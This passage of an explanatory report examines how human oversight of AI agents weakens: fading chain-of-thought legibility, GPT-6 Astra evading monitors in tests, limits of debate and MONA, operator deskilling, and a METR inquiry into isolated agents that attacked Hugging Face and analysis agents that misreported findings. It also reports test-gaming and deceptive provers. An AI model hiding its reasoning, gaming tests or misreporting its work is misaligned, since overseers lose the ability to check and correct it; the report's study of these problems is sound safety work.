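- Developers may scale up training that rewards only correct results, which gives the model no reason to keep writing in ordinary language.
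- They may train the reasoning itself, for example to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive, so that it no longer reflects how the model reaches its decisions.
- Training on the final answers may change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parts of the model often produce both.
- New designs may let models do long chains of reasoning internally, without writing anything down.

Pachocki, one of the paper's authors, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. Reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning untouched. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and they can do much more without writing any reasoning.

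That last cause matters most for the erosion argument. If a model has to write down its steps, an operator has something to read, however capable the model is. Once the model learns to do a task internally, the operator no longer has those steps to read.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to. The overview adds that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model can thus behave better and be harder to check, which leaves outsiders with less evidence that its behavior has improved.

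According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning. When it writes at length, monitors recover most of what they had lost, though in a few kinds of test the reasoning remains less faithful or harder to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examined the model before release, found that without written reasoning, Astra could solve much longer competition maths problems than its predecessor, Sol. AISI estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

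AISI also looked at whether people could follow the text. Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. Its writing is generally still understandable, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, though some would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI tested single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less readable late in a long task, when operators are most likely to need to pay attention.

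Users of an agent often see only a summary of its reasoning. In AISI's tests on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing. An operator who planned to read the reasoning would have had nothing to read for most of the run, however clearly the model had written it.

These results show the most an operator could learn from the text, not how much operators actually understand. Levy and colleagues found that people did little better than chance at identifying which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. If operators already learn little about this from the text, they lose little when it becomes shorter. They may lose more of the simpler information, such as whether the agent has announced a plan to get around a restriction.

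How far the decline will go depends on its cause. OpenAI attributes it to a rise in general capability. If that is correct, each better model should be harder to read than the last, as the erosion argument predicts. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, accepts that capability explains part of the decline but argues that the rest is larger than earlier trends would predict. It estimates that general progress alone would have given Astra a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning.

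One suspected cause is Astra's switch to a looped Transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers more than once and can therefore do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI says the switch had little effect on how well monitors can read Astra. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

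Developers can change the design or the training if either caused the decline, though they may have to give up some performance, but they have fewer options if the cause is capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, where OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

### AI help for the overseer

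When operators cannot judge a system's work alone, other AI systems might help them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as research into how a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term amplified oversight. Amplified oversight aims to let people judge an output as well as they would if they knew all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to think about them.

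Debate is one way to try to oversee work that exceeds what operators know. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Each benefits from exposing errors in the other's case, so they should narrow a long argument down to the point on which they disagree, and the judge has to settle only that point. If both systems argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can in theory decide every problem in the class PSPACE. This class is believed to contain much harder problems than NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge could check directly.

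Debate has worked in experiments with people. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they had not read, after two language models that had read them argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people without this help. But the judges lacked only facts, which a debater could supply by quoting the story. Quotations would not be enough for a judge who had to decide whether a step involving class field towers was valid, because that judge would also lack the concepts.

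Debate also depends on the truth being easier to argue for than against. Engels and colleagues point out that some positions may be easier to defend whether or not they are true, and that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. In their experiments, more capable judges were more accurate on three of the four sets of questions, but the judge's ability made hardly any difference on the fourth.

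If the gap is too wide for one step, a trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Whether a chain helps depends on how much the task favours the overseer. Take a system rated 400 points above its overseer in general ability, in a game where ratings rise in step with general ability:

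| Number of steps | Success if neither side has an advantage | Success if the overseer has a 300-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% |

The results in the first column get worse with every step because each step adds another chance of failure. With a 300-point advantage, two steps are better than one, but adding a third makes the results worse.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points, chains of this kind would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing between two answers. All four rates are projections from fitted curves, and nobody knows where a human operator would fall on these scales. Still, the rates are far below what a company would need if it relied on oversight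 alone to prevent serious harm.

### Training systems to stay within reach

Developers can also change what they reward, so that the system has less reason to do things its overseers cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a method in 2025 under the name MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for everything that follows from it:

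rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number of at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. A system can therefore learn to take an action that looks pointless now because it leads to a large reward ten steps later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of the action:

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is high if the overseer expects the action to be useful. The system can still take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they are worthwhile.

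In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that its program would pass. Under MONA it did not, because the overseer gave weak tests no credit and the model's reward for writing tests did not depend on whether its program later passed them.

MONA assumes that the overseer can recognise a good action before seeing its results. If they cannot, the system loses a useful ability along with a dangerous one. An overseer who did not see how class field towers related to points in a plane might have given no credit for the step that led to the Erdős disproof. MONA also blocks only tricks that need several steps, so it still rewards a single harmful action that looks good to the overseer.

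Other training methods aim to produce answers that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using an idea that *Confirmation bias* traces to Anil and colleagues (2021). They trained a large model, the prover, to solve school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded the prover in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another for wrong solutions that convinced it. The wrong solutions taught the verifier what to look for. They alternated between training the prover and training the verifier.

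People with limited time then checked solutions from different stages of training. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the deceptive prover's less accurately. The improvement with the helpful prover is one of the few cases in which a change in training has measurably made a model's work easier for people to check, but the same process can also produce a model that is better at fooling them.

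A model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method also needs known answers during training, which are available for school maths but not for most of an agent's work. It also assumes that whatever is hard for a small model to follow is hard for a person too. Poché and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that language models can share one another's mistakes is a reason to doubt that they will always make the same mistakes as people.

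Training a model to give readable answers may make its reasoning less honest. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the chain of thought, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. But Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding answers for looking good can also affect the reasoning before them. A developer who makes a model's answers easier to check should therefore also measure whether its reasoning has become less revealing.

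### Teaching people and reading internal states

People can learn from machines, but the erosion argument treats the operator's knowledge as fixed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero's internal states for patterns that influenced its moves, and discarded those that another program could not learn from examples or that already appeared in human games.

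For each remaining idea, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero used it. Four grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then chose moves in new positions that involved the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first ones. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the same people were tested before and after. The four are also among the best players in the world, so they may learn such ideas faster than other people would.

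People also caught up with a machine when they translated the Erdős disproof, but it took nine mathematicians, including a Fields Medal winner, to absorb that one proof. A company whose agent introduces a new technique every week can't wait for its engineers to learn each one. Teaching is more promising when the agent reuses the same ideas, as AlphaZero did, because an engineer who has learned one can judge many later actions.

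Monitors that read a model's internal states could in principle work even if the model writes nothing down. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to the network and combine them with monitoring of the model's written reasoning. This approach assumes that researchers can tell what a pattern of internal activity means. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents this way still needed research breakthroughs.

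Park gives a very small-scale example in which the approach worked completely. Researchers trained a small network to do modular arithmetic, the kind in which 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a clock face. They analyzed the network and found that it had learned, without being taught the method, to turn addition into rotation around a circle using the Fourier transform. The researchers could identify this method only because they already knew it from their own training. If the network had learned a method unknown to people, they might have been left with numbers they could not interpret.

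A company could still use a detector that reacts to a suspicious internal pattern without explaining it. The detector could pause the coding agent and call an engineer before the agent deletes the orders. She would know that something may be wrong, but she would know no more about databases than before when deciding whether to let the agent continue.

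## When operators lose the time and practice to understand

The engineer's knowledge of databases may also fade while the agent does the work. The agent could then become harder for her to supervise even if it never changed, because she would have less practice than when she started, or more of its work to read.

### The practice that supervision needs

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Automation leaves operators to check that the system is working and to take over when it isn't. Both tasks depend on knowledge that operators used to keep fresh by running the process themselves. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and this kind of knowledge develops only when they act on it and see what happens. After years of watching an automatic process, an operator may therefore be a beginner again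 when it fails and controlling it takes unusual skill.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. When an agent that has been working for two hours sends an engineer an approval request, the engineer rarely gets that time.

Watching a system is a poor substitute for operating it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

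The first people to supervise an automated system have usually done its work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these supervisors relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Scores on a company's comprehension tests could therefore stay high for years, then fall as it hires engineers who have never run a server without an agent.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and some of it concerns physical skills, such as timing, that reading a trace does not require. Its points about knowledge and attention apply more directly to overseeing agents, and researchers have since measured some of the effects it describes.

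### More changes than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company merges them. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

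The company had 3.1 times as many changes as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewer checked it | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If the percentages and the volumes share a baseline, 11 of every 100 changes in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and 99 of those 310 had no human review.

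Meanwhile, the share of changes that the company merged drifted down only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change also fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if reviewers had let through many more such faults.

Merge and revert rates are weak evidence that reviewers still understood what they approved. The merge rate counts what reviewers accept, so it rises when they approve everything unread. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, and people who understand less of the code will notice fewer faults. He et al. add that these rates miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

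Flat rates can also hide two trends that offset each other. Suppose 2 percent of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 70 percent of those, so 0.6 percent of all changes are faulty and get through. If better tools then halve the share of faulty changes, but reviewers catch only 35 percent of them, 0.65 percent get through. The revert rate would barely move, although reviewers had become half as good at finding faults. The company could distinguish this from stable understanding only by testing the reviewers on known faults.

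When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month at this company, those written with AI were as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. The extra volume seems to have reduced the attention reviewers gave to all changes, not just those written with AI.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024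 to below 30 percent. This group's changes were therefore already reviewed less often than others' before coding agents came into use.

Changes may also get the least review when their authors know the code least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members.

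### Reconstructing the work afterwards

A company might accept that nobody reads most of its AI agents' work and plan to investigate if something goes wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrates what such an investigation can involve. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

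Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits. These agents, which often directed further agents, looked for patterns and chose a few excerpts for people to read. The investigators also drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

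The AI agents' analysis was hard to check because it ran to more than a thousand pages and often did not highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of data. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever transcript they were reading, and one did not make clear that an action it described was deceptive. The model doing the analysis was one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misreported some of what it read.

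METR concluded that it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but that it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Few companies will face an incident of this size, and Grigorev could work out what had happened from a single session. But a company whose agents produce more than its people can read will probably have to rely on other agents to explain a failure, and will then have to supervise those agents too.

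### Learning with AI help

Lost practice is a particular problem for people who are still learning the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them regularly used the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code and the concepts behind the library, three areas that Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI-written code.

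The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, with the widest gap on finding errors, according to InfoQ (2026). The overall difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin attribute the better scores of the group without the assistant to the errors its members ran into and had to fix themselves.

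The way people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and from 24 to 39 percent in the three where they relied on the assistant to write or debug the code. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. Each average is also based on very few people, since about 26 were spread over six patterns.

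In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions the popular reading of the trial as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial covered only one unfamiliar library, less than an hour of work and a quiz soon afterwards. It measured how much people learned, so it cannot show that experienced engineers forget what they already know. Participants used a chat assistant, and an agent that did the whole task might leave them even less to practise.

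Other trials have found effects in both directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Trials with 1,222 participants in total found a loss of about 0.42, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The gains in Contractor and Reyes's trial likewise went mostly to people who had asked for explanations. Employers therefore have some reason to teach new operators to ask an agent why its solution works, though none of these trials randomly assigned participants to a way of using AI.

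### Doctors who go back to working without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they work. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations that these doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

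The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the software may not have caused the fall. According to the review, the season, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain it. For example, doctors might have used the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the other examinations.

A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with the software and 36.3 percent once they stopped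 using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after did not differ significantly. This trial had no control group either, and some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows a fall as large as from 28 to about 23 percent, and the adjusted Polish interval allows one as small as about 2 points, so a modest loss is consistent with both. There is also some evidence that the software helps beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with it later performed better than those who trained without it, though they studied only six doctors.

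All these studies measured how well doctors find growths on their own. That skill should help them notice growths the software misses, but the results don't show how often they do.

### The case for supporting the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, long use of agents weakens the attention, judgment and expertise that people need to oversee them. They add that this could make the agents worse, because developers often train models on people's feedback. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, the training rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Operators find these harder to question, so they approve even more.

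They propose giving overseers' mental needs the same importance as the agent's capability. Developers could have operators record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so operators can judge them together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, divide long runs among several people and have everyone regularly do some work without AI. Employers should also stop rewarding overseers for how much work they get through, and should not give the job to anyone who benefits from an approval.

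Mitchell and colleagues argue for this position but do not test the supports. They acknowledge that monitoring how operators do their reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. Some of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' accounts of their own work.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This makes adaptation look difficult but doesn't rule it out, and the Norwegian doctors used their software without any measurable loss. A company should therefore judge each proposed support on its own evidence.

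### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

**Limits on workload** have the most support. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often after many requests, and Endsley and colleagues found that awareness fell as workload rose. When the load doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers gave more approvals without comment, and the number of comments per reviewer did not rise. This evidence does not show how many agents one person can safely supervise. The half-hour limit on vigilance doesn't show this either, because it applies to watching a display on which little happens, and a busy trace is tiring for other reasons.

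A company can find out how many trajectories its operators can review well by planting the same faults in weeks with light and heavy review loads. Suppose 1 percent of trajectories are faulty, and an operator catches 80 percent of faults when reviewing 15 trajectories a day but 60 percent when reviewing 30. Over 100 days, the operator would catch 12 faults and miss 3 with the lighter load, and catch 18 and miss 12 with the heavier one. A manager who counted only the faults caught would choose the heavier load, even though the operator misses four times as many faults with it. With the lighter load, the company needs a second operator or fewer agents, or it has to decide openly which work nobody will review.

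**Practice without AI** follows from Bainbridge's argument, and she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports such practice for people learning a new tool. Nobody appears to have tested whether it preserves experienced operators' ability to catch an agent's faults, or how much practice that would require. Half a day every two weeks would take 5 percent of working time. It makes sense to spend that time on the skills supervision requires, such as tracing a fault through server logs or restoring a database from a backup, since an engineer can supervise an agent without remembering the exact syntax of every command. Where practice on live systems is too risky, operators can use a simulator. But Bainbridge warns that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so the exercises should teach general ways of investigating a problem.

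**Planting faults in normal work** works better as a measurement than as a cure. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed fault should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. This is sensible if the company looks at several misses, since even a good operator misses one occasionally. A team of fifteen operators who each get one planted fault a week gives 195 answers in a quarter. A company needs about 138 independent answers in each of two quarters to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in the team's hit rate from 80 to 65 percent.

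Bainbridge considered it a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. A company that plants faults can reduce the risk of losing operators' trust by telling them about the practice and identifying each planted fault afterwards, so that they can judge the agent by its real mistakes.

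**Regular retesting** can reveal a decline but does not prevent one, so poor results need to lead to training or a lighter load. The example requirement for the coding agent repeats the test every six months. If the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, the loss appeared within three months, so a six-month interval could leave an operator whose skill has declined in charge for a long time. Quarterly tests would be safer until a company has its own evidence. As with the pass mark, the company should rely mainly on the group's results. It should also report new operators separately, because veterans' scores can hide that recent recruits never acquired the skill.

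### Supervising at a higher level

The opposing view is that operators do not need to preserve all their old skills, because their work will be to set goals and limits, direct several agents and judge the results. Shen and Tamkin themselves mention factory robots and accounting software as earlier cases in which people moved from doing a task to supervising it or to higher-level work.

Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, offer some evidence that this is happening. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 12.4 percent described new kinds of work centred on building for AI agents and directing them. Another 36.9 percent described work they could not do before, which could be a warning sign, since they may be supervising work they have never done unaided. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its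 own work, so developers have to keep supplying the judgment. They recommend a path on which developers' judgment grows along with the AI's skill. The survey cannot show whether developers' judgment is growing, because it asked what they could now do and did not test how well they supervised.

Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She called this task impossible if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, since the operator would then have no sound basis for judging the decisions. Her objection is weaker where an operator can check the result without repeating the work, as when an engineer compares the output of two database queries.

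Some faults are also easier to see from a higher level. An operator who remembers that the request said two years can reject a 12-month cutoff without knowing how the database works. But Grigorev had a clear goal and was following the agent's progress, and he still missed a replaced file. An operator who looks only at goals and results would have learned about that file only after the deletion.

To test the opposing view, a company could randomly assign operators either to approve individual actions or to set goals and limits and then review plans, alarms and results. Both groups would supervise the same agents for the same number of hours, with the same planted faults. Some faults should conflict openly with the goal, and others should be visible only in the details. The company would measure how many harmful actions each group let through, how many sound ones it stopped, and how long it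 took to repair the damage on a copy of the system.

A test of this claim would have to repeat its measurements after a year or more, because the claim is about people whose manual skills have had time to fade. Both groups should also include operators who have never done the work by hand. If these operators supervise from the higher level as well as veterans, Bainbridge's worry about later generations does not apply to this work. If only the veterans do well, the arrangement depends on skills that new operators are not acquiring.
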